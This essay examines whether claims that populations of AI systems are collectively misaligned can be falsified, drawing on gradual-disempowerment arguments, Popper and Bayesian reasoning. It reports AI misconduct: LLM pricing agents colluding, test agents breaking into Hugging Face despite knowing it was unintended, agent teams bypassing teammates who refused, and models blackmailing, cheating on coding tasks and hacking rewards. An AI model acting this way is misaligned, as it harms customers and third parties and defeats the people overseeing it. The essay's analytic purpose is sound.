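# Falsifiability of claims that AI systems are collectively misaligned

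## What is claimed when a society of AI systems is called misaligned

In AI safety research, a system is aligned to the extent that it does what people want. The term first described single machines. Some researchers now also apply it to populations of AI systems, and to the economies or governments that run on them. They argue that such a population can be misaligned even when every system in it does what its users ask. People disagree about whether this claim is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. The disagreement matters in practice because a government cannot use a claim that fits every possible observation to decide when to act or when to stop worrying.

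Pricing software is a small example of how AI systems that each work as intended can produce a bad result together. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated markets with a few sellers and let large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, set the prices. Prices and profits quickly rose above competitive levels. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes this as autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that no human designed the software to collude. Each seller made more profit at the customers' expense, but someone who checked the agents one at a time could find each of them doing its job.

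Examining individual agents is still useful here. Fish and colleagues found that harmless-looking changes in the wording of the instructions changed prices a good deal, and that concerns about price wars contributed to the result. But a single agent's transcript can't establish that a price is too high. That requires comparing the whole market with a competitive one. Economists can calculate the competitive price, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a culture or a state.

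### From one system to many

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, traces the modern concern with alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The word "purpose" is ambiguous. Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Großmann lists instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as possible targets, and a system can meet one without meeting another. For example, a chatbot that carries out a foolish instruction to the letter fails to serve the user's interests.

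Großmann wants the target, whichever one is chosen, to be set before anyone looks at the results. Suppose an AI system had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It would have been aligned by what people knew and wanted then. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on outcomes would reclassify the system as misaligned. Such a test could count almost any harm as misalignment, because almost anything that goes wrong can be called "unintended" afterward. Harm is also an unreliable sign of misalignment, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none.

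Agent-level misalignment occurs when one system departs from its own target, and it can happen even when many systems act together. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident. Großmann recounts that agents recognised the attack was unintended and continued anyway, one of them noting "task impossible, peers doing it". The peers' behaviour clearly mattered, but an investigator could find the fault by reading what individual agents wrote.

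A society of AI systems is misaligned as a whole when its joint result departs from what people want, which can happen even if no member fails at its own task. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, imagine AI agents that negotiate the delivery of medical aid after an earthquake. One acts for a charity that wants aid to go where the need is greatest, two for governments that want their own citizens served first, and one for a logistics company that wants to keep costs down. The people in greatest need can still go without aid even if every agent represents its client faithfully and the aid arrives.

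Some experimental evidence bears on the distinction. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, compared teams of AI agents with the same model working alone on business tasks. The teams served the business goals better but followed the developer's published rules of conduct less well. In the consultancy tasks, the lone model scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 ethics scale, and 2.27 points higher after the researchers removed every case of refusal. One cause was that agents stopped emailing teammates who refused to contribute and passed the work along without them, so the final proposal barely reflected the refusals.

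That looks like an effect of the arrangement, though not a pure case, because the agents that went on writing the proposal were also falling short of the rules. Großmann points out that no study of this type has shown its individual agents to be perfectly aligned before they interact. Shen and colleagues make a claim they call "deliberately narrow", that in some realistic situations a single agent's good conduct does not carry over to an organisation of its copies. This is enough to show that we cannot infer that a group is safe from the safety of its members. But a simulated consultancy is very different from a society, and the claim does not show that the societies people actually live in have gone wrong.

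### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the main text on whole societies. It defines alignment in a footnote as "the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want (individually or collectively)", which applies to both an AI model and a national economy. This definition makes alignment a matter of degree. It also sets aside whether a system is ethical or just, so an economy that efficiently satisfies an unjust desire counts as aligned to that extent. The phrase "individually or collectively" leaves a hard problem unresolved, because what people want individually can differ from what they want collectively. Other writers define collective misalignment differently.

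The argument has six claims.

1. People live among large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which human action influences and which shape the future in turn. These systems are at present fairly aligned, but nothing makes that automatic.
2. Two things maintain the alignment. People steer the systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought in order to run, and this need ties them to human interests without anyone having planned it.
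3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both ties weaken, and what the systems produce might drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse. Economic power can buy favourable regulation, for instance, which brings in more economic power.
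6. If the systems become more and more misaligned, especially all at once, people would probably end up disempowered, meaning unable to command resources or influence outcomes. With enough disempowerment even staying alive may become unfeasible.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim, which Kulveit and colleagues illustrate with coffee. In a rich country, anyone with a little money can reliably buy a cup. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas make this possible, mostly out of self-interest. The economy looks helpful to the drinker because he or she has money to spend, which comes mainly from being able to do useful work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and the share of output that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for over a century, so the same people both produce and buy the goods. If AI does the work instead, money by default stops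 flowing mainly to workers. The supply chain may then run better than ever, but there is less incentive to use it to provide coffee for people.

The same reasoning applies to states and cultures. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue offer some indication of what happens when a government needs these people less. Ideas and customs need people to carry them, so those that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. One system also cannot simply rescue another. If a state taxes AI profits and distributes the money, citizens keep an income, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

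The drift can happen without anyone planning it, as companies, governments and private people respond to ordinary incentives. It can continue, as Kulveit and colleagues write, "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification of its goals". Stricter testing of individual models would therefore not detect it.

### Diagnosis, tendency and forecast

Writers on collective misalignment often conflate the claims that a society is misaligned now, that societies of a certain kind drift toward misalignment, and that this drift will end in a permanent loss of human influence. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others.

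*Memetic Capture* (2026), a policy paper on AI and culture, makes a diagnosis when it calls cultural misalignment "not a speculative future". It argues that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics, shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, and cites a single work from 2014 for all of this. It also describes a spiral in which misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, then misaligned regulation, then more AI and worse culture. This second claim is about a tendency, and even solid evidence about social media today would not establish it. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the decline may have begun long before AI, and asks how anyone determines that civilisation still organises itself around human flourishing. That is also a fair question for Kulveit and colleagues, whose first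 claim is a diagnosis that reaches the opposite conclusion.

A diagnosis is settled by measuring the present against a standard of what people want, which requires no theory of causes or view of the future. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a quantified diagnosis. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and found severe potential in fewer than one in a thousand. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and they are careful to separate the topics. The figure measures what a single chat might do to an individual, so a low rate neither supports nor undermines the societal thesis, which is about people losing their place in the systems that matter.

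To claim a tendency is to make a causal claim that when reliance on people falls, alignment falls as a result, other things being equal. Testing it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if reliance had stayed the same. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) calls this counterfactual prediction and treats it as a separate task from description and ordinary prediction, with its own requirements for data and assumptions. A rising trend alone does not establish causation. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they decline to name a cause, since the mix of people who submit ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

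A tendency can also be real without causing visible drift, because labour law, elections or stubbornness may counteract it. So a decade of stability does not by itself refute the tendency, and anyone testing it has to say how strong the opposing forces were.

Dates and probabilities make forecasts of gradual disempowerment easier to test, but only somewhat. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, mostly makes conditional claims, but it quotes the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, and puts four fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70–80%, according to the summary of his August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Critch's figures imply only a 40% chance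 for the 2030s, so finding people still in control in 2041 would not strongly contradict his forecast. Duvenaud's figure covers several routes to disaster. He told Wiblin that the most likely future goes some way along gradual disempowerment and then meets a failure of ordinary alignment or a faster takeover, so even a catastrophe would not show that the gradual process had caused it.

Predicting an outcome and explaining its cause are separate tasks, and success at one "does not establish success at another" (*Statistics in the Age of AI*, 2026). A forecaster may be right about the loss of human influence for the wrong reasons. The forecast may also fail because people push back, even if the pull toward that loss is exactly as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

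The sociological objection to the thesis targets this step. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios extrapolate present trends, count only the feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". On this view, history contains more strikes, backlashes and reversals than these scenarios allow for. The charge is slightly too strong, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider checks and balances, and argue that using one system to restrain another can backfire. But they argue this from plausible mechanisms and historical examples, without estimating how strong resistance would be. A forecast of permanent loss depends on that strength, though the claimed tendency mostly survives the objection.

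### Why good news may not count

The worry about falsifiability arises from what *Gradual Disempowerment* says people would see as disempowerment progressed. In its milder scenario, Kulveit and colleagues expect strong growth and "apparent prosperity", which may mask the shift in economic power. People might keep considerable wealth while making a shrinking share of decisions. A state that had replaced its officials with AI could look efficient and even benevolent, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Human art and custom might flourish as never before while mattering less and less. The paper also says that some harms may be hard to recognise in advance, and that systems' dependence on people is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a world without it.

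A period of calm is also consistent with the claim that AI systems are collectively misaligned. Duvenaud told Wiblin that the short run probably "looks really good for the average human", with cheaper goods and better services, and that things might then stay more or less fine for a long time. In his account, the frightening phase comes later, when some basic resource such as land or power grows scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

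User satisfaction is not clearly evidence against the claim either. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval from users than average. They suggest that either short-term preferences are a poor guide to people's long-term interests, or people have a robust desire to defer. If the first explanation is right, a high rating might even be a warning sign.

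Critics have already called claims about other AI risks unfalsifiable. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, the investor Marc Andreessen holds that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation, and that arguments for AI catastrophe are claims of this kind. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. The three run an AI company and so have an interest in the answer, though that does not make them wrong. Neither criticism is about populations of obedient systems, where the charge of unfalsifiability might seem stronger. A takeover would at least be conspicuous, but a society in which AI is slowly making people irrelevant could for years have the same economic growth, public order and user satisfaction as one that AI serves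 well. If unemployment or unrest came instead, a believer could take that as the first sign that people were becoming irrelevant.

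## When an observation counts against a claim

In the 1930s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory has to rule out some possible observations. "All swans are white" rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it, though no number of white ones can prove it. Popper contrasted Albert Einstein's general relativity with the psychologist Alfred Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority explain behaviour. General relativity implied that the sun bends starlight by a definite amount, so the astronomers who measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse could have refuted it by finding a different amount. Adler's theory, Popper noticed, could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who jumps in to save it. On that theory, the first man needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

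According to EBSCO's *Falsifiability rule*, Popper held that a meaningful test must put the theory at real risk of being refuted. Someone who treats prosperity as a mask for collective misalignment, and unemployment as its first symptom, does not put the claim at risk, because neither outcome could count against it. But this is a fault only in that way of holding the claim. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies serve people partly because they need them. Their argument would be false if a society stopped needing people's work, had no other strong force holding it in place, and still served them just as well for generations, though it is unclear whether anyone could recognise such a society.

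### What a failed prediction refutes

Refuting a claim is more complicated than the swan example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the point to all knowledge in 1951. To get a prediction from a theory, a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the starting conditions and whatever else might interfere. If theory T and assumptions A together imply observation O, and O fails to appear, then T and A can't both be true, but logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. This is called the Duhem-Quine problem, and it means that a claim is falsifiable only given some stated background assumptions.

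When a prediction fails, it can be right to reject an assumption behind it and keep the theory. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another one had to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed it. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit.

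Claims about whole societies need many more assumptions than claims about orbits. Suppose a country hands half of its administrative work to AI, and ten years later a survey finds the government as responsive to citizens as before. A defender of the gradual disempowerment thesis could answer that the survey measures politeness rather than responsiveness, that ten years is too short, that the AI helped officials without replacing them, or that unusually strong courts kept the government responsive. Any of these might be true, but a defender who can always find another answer will never have to give up the thesis.

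Researchers can limit this by checking the assumptions separately, and preferably early. They could first try the survey in countries where nearly everyone agrees that the government has stopped listening. If the scores don't fall there, the survey is no good, and they have learned this before anyone had a stake in the answer. Popper's own remedy was a rule of conduct: accept a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. Le Verrier's planets met this standard, because anyone with a good telescope could look for them. (Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher of science, judged such rescues by whether they predict new facts.)

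Some philosophers think falsifiability is too blunt a tool. John Norton argues in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* that evidence supports theories in ways too complicated for a single test to separate the two. An essay in Scientific American adds that scientists go by the preponderance of evidence, so opponents of vaccination refute nothing by citing a single contrary result. This helps believers in collective misalignment less than it might seem, because it is a large body of evidence that can protect a theory against a stray result, and gradual disempowerment doesn't have that much evidence yet.

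### Three faults under one name

People use the word "unfalsifiable" for several different faults, and it matters which one they have found.

Some claims are compatible with every possible outcome, such as "AI will change how much influence people have, in ways that are hard to foresee." Collecting more data can't test such a claim, so the person who made it has to rewrite it.

Other claims rule out something definite that nobody can check yet. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected one in 2015. The prediction was correct, but for most of that century no instrument could test it. The claim that governments will stop answering to citizens once AI does nine tenths of all paid work is similarly untestable for now, because no country is anywhere near that point. Researchers can wait, or look for a smaller version of the same process that has already happened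 somewhere.

The remaining fault is in how people respond when a prediction fails. Suppose a researcher predicts that AI will reduce workers' share of national income, the share holds steady, and the researcher then says that disempowerment was always about culture. Both versions of the claim might be easy to test, but the researcher has switched from one to the other without counting the failed prediction against the first. Scientists often revise their theories, and that is fine. But Popper's followers insist that an amended theory is a new theory, however similar it looks, and that confidence in the old one doesn't carry over to it.

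Vague wording makes this last fault hard to prove. If nobody wrote down what the theory predicted, a critic can't show that its defenders changed the prediction, and the defenders can sincerely believe they didn't.

### Claims without a date

Events could at any time confirm the claim that AI will eventually take control of society from humans. No finite period of human control could refute it, because the takeover might still be ahead. Popper noted the same asymmetry in claims that something exists. For example, a single sighting would prove that there is a black swan somewhere, but a failed search wouldn't rule one out, because the searchers might have missed it.

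Claims that people will permanently lose control are harder to test. They could still be true while people are in charge, because the loss may come later. If people did lose control, that wouldn't fully confirm the claims, because people might regain it. Extinction would settle the matter, but no one would be left to record the result.

Adding a date to a claim makes it easier for observations to count against it. A simplified version of Andrew Critch's forecast gives a 40% chance of losing control in the 2030s and a 10% chance of losing it later. If the 2030s pass without the loss, 60 of the original 100 percentage points remain, and 10 of those are on a later loss, so the forecaster should lower the estimate from 50% to 10/60, or about 17%. Someone who had said only "50%, eventually" would not have to make this change.

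Observations can also count against a claim that gives a yearly probability. Suppose one claim puts the chance of a serious loss of human influence at 5% in each year that it hasn't yet happened, and a rival claim holds that it will never happen. The probability of twenty years without such a loss is about 0.36 (0.95^20) if the 5% claim is true, and 1 if the rival is. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should end with 26% confidence in the 5% claim. At 1% a year, the same twenty years would lower confidence only from 50% to 45%. So even a human lifetime without such a loss would barely count against a claim with a low enough rate. A forecaster who lowers the rate a little after every such year is again redefining the claim.

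### How far an observation should move someone

A 70% forecast is consistent with either outcome, so neither outcome strictly refutes it. The same is true of a claim that some tendency usually prevails. For such claims, it is more useful to work out how much an observation should change someone's confidence in the claim.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation counts for or against a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a named rival is true. By Bayes's rule, the odds on the claim after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

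Suppose an indicator, such as workers' share of national income, has a 0.9 chance of falling over the next decade if AI is making people dispensable, and a 0.6 chance if the rival explanation, ordinary economic change, is true instead. An observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of 0.5.

| What happens | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio | New confidence in the claim |
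|---|---|---|---|---|
| The indicator falls | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| It does not fall | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The claim predicted a fall, but observing one raises the observer's probability for the claim only from 0.5 to 0.6, because a fall was also likely under the rival explanation. The absence of a fall counts against the claim much more strongly than a fall counts for it. If both explanations had given a fall the same 0.6 chance, the likelihood ratio would be 1 whether or not a fall occurred, and a decade of data would not help the observer choose between them.

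Nobody can expect a test to make them more confident on average. At even odds, the observer expects a fall with probability 0.75, so their average confidence after the test is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is where they began. So anyone who would count unemployment as a sign that AI is making people irrelevant has to count continued employment as evidence against this, at least a little. Likewise, anyone who treats glowing user ratings as a warning sign ought to find poor ratings reassuring. A believer who finds that absurd should conclude that ratings aren't evidence in either direction.

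How strongly a falling labour share supports the disempowerment thesis depends as much on the rival explanation as on the fall itself. If a fall had only a 0.2 chance under the rival explanation, the same fall would have raised confidence in the thesis from 0.5 to about 0.82.

The weakness of this approach is that any figure such as 0.9 is for now a judgment, because no one has derived one from the disempowerment thesis. That is tolerable if people state their figures before they see the data, because then they can't choose figures that make the data favor their own view.

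According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. The test in the worked example isn't severe, because the indicator still falls six times in ten if the rival is true, so a false claim would pass that often. If the rival had made a fall very unlikely, with a probability of, say, 0.05, a false claim would have failed 95% of the time, and passing would be impressive.

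The severity of a test also depends on how investigators searched for the result. Suppose they track twenty independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of falling sharply for reasons unrelated to the claim. The chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they publish only the one that fell, they have run a test they were likely to pass whether or not the claim was true. A careful Bayesian would also account for the search, but readers can easily overlook it when they see only one striking graph.

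Reassuring results need the same scrutiny. For example, finding that every model is obedient does not severely test the claim that the society running on them is aligned, because people who think that society is misaligned also expect the models to be obedient.

### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

The best-known recent dispute over falsifiability in AI safety is about single powerful systems. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained by anything like current methods will end up with preferences alien to human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues ask them for testable predictions about the weaker systems that come earlier, since it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They also complain that it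 "only ever explains data after the fact". In their telling, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said that their views had been compatible with all this from the start.

Barnett and colleagues deliberately leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their claims or had always made vague ones. The answer matters to an argument about the theory, though perhaps not to one about character. Vague claims need to be made more precise, while claims that someone has quietly replaced may already have been refuted.

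The essay also presents evidence against the theory, which is in tension with calling it unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares cite real incidents as support, including models that blackmailed people in tests, models that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot, Grok, that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, so it fits a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They add that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, though the theory would most naturally predict it. If they are right on either point, the theory has consequences for present systems and the evidence goes against it. Their two criticisms are compatible only if the charge of unfalsifiability is about how the theory's defenders respond to contrary evidence.

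Yudkowsky and Soares have a better answer on friendly behaviour than the essay allows. Developers train chatbots until they sound friendly, so a chatbot will sound friendly whatever is going on inside it. In terms of the worked example, friendly talk has nearly the same probability on both theories, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Barnett and colleagues object that one could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be generous or might be planning to poison the office, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

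That suspicion is implausible because people have long experience of coworkers, hardly any of whom turned out to be poisoners. It starts out tiny, and the cookies don't change it because they are uninformative. Nobody has comparable experience of machines more capable than people. Barnett and colleagues would say that the long record of technologies becoming safer through trial and error can take the place of that experience, while Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is an exception to that record. They therefore disagree mostly about how confident to be before seeing how AI systems behave, and friendly chatbots can't resolve that.

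Supporters of the book also reject the criticism that its theory has made no successful predictions. One of them, Duncan Sabien, says that core predictions from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, are coming true in current systems, and lists emergent drives, deception, hacking and brittle proxies. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of Barnett and colleagues answered such claims with an example from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius and collected the reward on each lap. Programmers knew before MIRI existed that systems could exploit rewards in this way, so seeing it again in today's models is only weak evidence that MIRI had special insight, though it does count against the view that the problem would vanish as models improved.

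### Whether the sceptic is equally untestable

The argument predates the essay. After MIRI (2024) announced a communications strategy built around its turn from technical research towards policy, critics objected that its researchers rarely predict anything new about the years before a catastrophe. Defenders replied that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so a theory can be unfalsifiable only relative to a rival that predicts the same things, and the rival is then just as untestable.

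Defenders illustrate this with a dog in a burning room. A pessimist says that the fire will grow and the dog will die. If someone else expects the fire to go out, the pessimist's predictions can be tested early, and they come true as the room gets hotter. But if the other person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks it will spare the dog, neither of them can offer a test until the end. Similarly, if believers and sceptics about AI catastrophe both expect ever more capable and mostly helpful machines until shortly before any catastrophe, seeing such machines in the meantime can't show that the sceptics are right.

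Critics of the symmetry argument point to two predictions, that Jesus will return and that he will not. A return tomorrow would refute the second, but another day without one would refute neither, so only the second can be refuted in finite time. Defenders reply that a believer presumably gives some small probability to a return tomorrow, so every day without one counts slightly against the belief. This reply works only if the believer assigns probabilities to particular days, which an undated prediction does not do.

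The critics also point to theories that allow more outcomes. Looking up could refute a theory that the sky must be green, but not a theory that it may or may not be green. Suppose some indicator has a 0.9 chance of falling under a sharp theory and a 0.5 chance under a permissive one, and an observer starts with equal confidence in both. If the indicator falls, confidence in the permissive theory drops from 0.5 to about 0.36. If it doesn't, confidence in the sharp theory drops from 0.5 to about 0.17. The defenders are therefore right that the same observation tests both theories, but the critics are right that the sharp theory is more exposed, since confidence in it could drop much further.

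Sceptics of collective misalignment can't cite growth and good order as a refutation, because Kulveit and colleagues also expect both in their milder scenario. Nor can sceptics claim to hold the more scientific view just because the other side has no test ready. It would be more productive for the two sides to look for a prediction on which they differ, such as whether governments will keep heeding citizens whose taxes they no longer need. A believer who won't say what should happen even in that case holds a theory that permits either outcome, and deserves less credit when events go the expected way.

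### Predicting the end without the middle

Defenders of MIRI also reply that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. A weak chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but can predict that it will win.

For some processes, the endpoint can be predicted more easily than the path. In good examples of this, people have independent grounds for trusting the predicted endpoint, such as a well-tested law of decay or thousands of finished games. Forecasters who can predict an endpoint can usually also predict something about the path. Climate scientists who project the climate of 2100 also project it for 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can predict where in the sky others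 will see it before it hits.

This reply is weaker for collective misalignment than for a single superintelligence. An AI that hides its aims until it can win might give little warning, so people who fear one can explain the lack of early evidence, however inconvenient that explanation is. But a gradual process has intermediate stages. If institutions drift away from people's interests as they come to depend on people less, there should be years when some institutions depend on people less than others do, and those institutions should on average serve people worse. Comfort and growth may well hide this from a casual observer, but researchers should still say where they expect the drift to appear first.

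In other respects, collectives are harder to test than single systems. Researchers can run one model thousands of times and vary its instructions, but there are only about two hundred countries, and they copy one another. There are also more rival explanations, since ageing populations, foreign competition and bad government can all weaken people's hold on their institutions without AI. As a result, many indicators will have likelihood ratios close to 1. The claim that a society departs from what people want is also less definite than the claim that a particular machine wants to kill people, because someone has to choose the standard for judging it. This gives a defender more room to redefine the claim after a failed prediction.

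### Acting before the test

An untestable claim can still be true. No finite period of observation could refute "AI will eventually take over", but a takeover would prove it, so its irrefutability is hardly a sign that it is false. When nobody can test a claim yet, the reason is that current instruments are too limited.

High confidence in a claim is hard to defend when no observation could lower it, because then no observation can have raised it either, and the confidence must come from argument alone. Argument is a legitimate kind of evidence, as it is in mathematics, and a reader of Barnett and colleagues reasonably complained that it is silly to answer a chain of logic by pointing out that it isn't an experiment. But arguments about societies rest on premises about how people and institutions behave, and doubts about those premises add up. If a conclusion needs five independent premises,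 each 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%, so someone who is 95% sure of an untested social theory probably hasn't multiplied the probabilities of its premises.

Some people in that discussion tried to settle the disagreement with bets. One offered bets of up to $10,000 against AI transforming the world soon. Ordinary bets don't work because someone who bets on a catastrophe can't spend the winnings if it happens. Another reader therefore suggested that the believer take $1,000 immediately and repay $2,000 in 2035, adjusted for investment returns, if the world is still normal. Such a bet requires both sides to name a date and a price, which most essays on the subject don't do. The result can't show why the world stayed normal or, if it didn't, which theory of catastrophe was right.

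Governments often have to decide before any test is possible, and whether they should wait depends on what they would give up by acting. Suppose that people would lose 100 units of whatever they value if they lost influence over society, and that a safeguard would halve the chance of this. If the chance is p, the safeguard saves 50p units on average. A safeguard that requires giving up 1 unit is therefore worth having whenever p is above 2%, and one that requires giving up 20 units only when p is above 40%. If p is the confidence in the claim from the worked example, the observation would leave it at either 0.6 or 0.2. The government should adopt the 1-unit safeguard at once, because it would want it after either result. It would want the 20-unit safeguard only if the result were 0.6, so waiting may be sensible if the delay does little harm.

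This reasoning is easy to abuse, since anyone can make a precaution look worthwhile by imagining a large enough loss. The calculation should also include the harm a precaution does. If a halt to AI delays medical progress, for example, people will die who might have lived. The response to asteroids is a decent model of how to proceed. After scientists concluded that an impact had probably killed off the dinosaurs, governments paid for telescopes instead of taking drastic precautions, and astronomers found that none of the largest nearby asteroids was due to hit the Earth any time soon.

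## What each definition of collective misalignment rules out

Researchers mean different things when they call a group of AI systems misaligned, as Großmann points out about recent experiments. In one, researchers compared a group's opinion with its members' default opinion, and in another they scored a team's work against a developer's ethical principles. An observation that refutes one of these claims may be irrelevant to the other, so anyone testing a claim has to know which definition it uses. Most such claims concern outcomes, influence, deviation or group agency.

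### Outcomes

Under the outcome definition, a population of AI systems is misaligned to the extent that its joint results fail to give people what they want. This applies the definition in the footnote of *Gradual Disempowerment* to a population. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a simple case in which AI agents draw on a shared energy reserve. Each withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand, but together the withdrawals can deplete the reserve and leave the whole group with worse service later.

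A claim that a particular population has this fault would be false if the reserve held steady and users kept getting the energy they wanted. But the claim has to specify a time period, since a reserve can serve everyone well for months before it runs out. Großmann likewise objects that judging alignment by its consequences leaves the time horizon unclear.

A claim that AI systems are collectively misaligned also has to state whose wishes count. The AI teams that Shen and colleagues studied gave their clients more of what they wanted and the developer less of what it wanted, so whether the teams were misaligned depends on which party's wishes an investigator uses as the standard.

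What people want can change too, partly because of AI. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which AI systems alter the preferences by which people later judge them. For instance, people who deal with AI every day may come to accept that it makes more of the decisions, and in 2036 be content with an arrangement they would have rejected in 2026. The arrangement is then misaligned by their old preferences but not by their new ones. Neither standard is obviously right. People may have had good reason to drop their old preferences, but judging by the new ones lets a system pass by changing what people want. A test can use either standard, provided the investigator chooses before seeing the results.

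### Influence

Under the influence definition, a population of AI systems is misaligned to the extent that people can no longer change what it does, regardless of what they receive from it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call the extreme case permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic way of regaining it, though people might still be alive and prosperous.

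This diagnosis would be refuted if people made a choice that went against what the systems were doing and the systems then changed course. If residents vote for lower taxes when the systems were about to lower them anyway, the tax cut doesn't show that the vote mattered. Similarly, ten years without complaints don't show what would have happened if someone had complained. The useful evidence comes from disputes, because influence depends on what would follow from a different choice.

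People can hand work to AI without losing influence over it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A woman who hires an accountant still controls her money as long as she can fire him. So the share of decisions that AI makes is, on its own, a poor measure of how much influence people still have.

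The definition also has to be about people acting together. One voter among 20,000 almost never decides an election, so if "people can no longer change what it does" meant any single person, every large democracy would already fail the test, regardless of AI. The definition also needs a comparison with the past, because people often had little influence over their governments before AI. Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point for measuring alignment, which makes the comparison harder, but a town's own record of disputed decisions would be a start.

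### Deviation

Under the deviation definition, a population is misaligned if it behaves differently from what its members' own dispositions would suggest. Researchers who run experiments on groups of language models favour this definition, but differ in how they work out the expected behaviour. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) defines a collective as misaligned when interaction makes it deviate from "its natural coordination behavior", meaning the opinion the group settles on when its members start out evenly divided. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) instead compares a single agent's initial preference with the choice the group converges on. Interaction can strengthen that preference, reverse it, or produce one where the single agent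 had none.

The claim that a group has deviated from its members' dispositions is wrong if the group reaches the outcome those dispositions favored. De Marzo and colleagues found a case of this. Agents running on one model always settled on renewable energy over fossil fuels, even when nearly all of them started out on the side of fossil fuels.

If 25 agents each have a 60% chance of favouring option A and decide by majority vote without influencing one another, the group will choose A about 85% of the time, because a majority vote magnifies a small lean. A researcher who expected 60% and observed 85% would wrongly conclude that the group had deviated from what its members' individual leanings predict.

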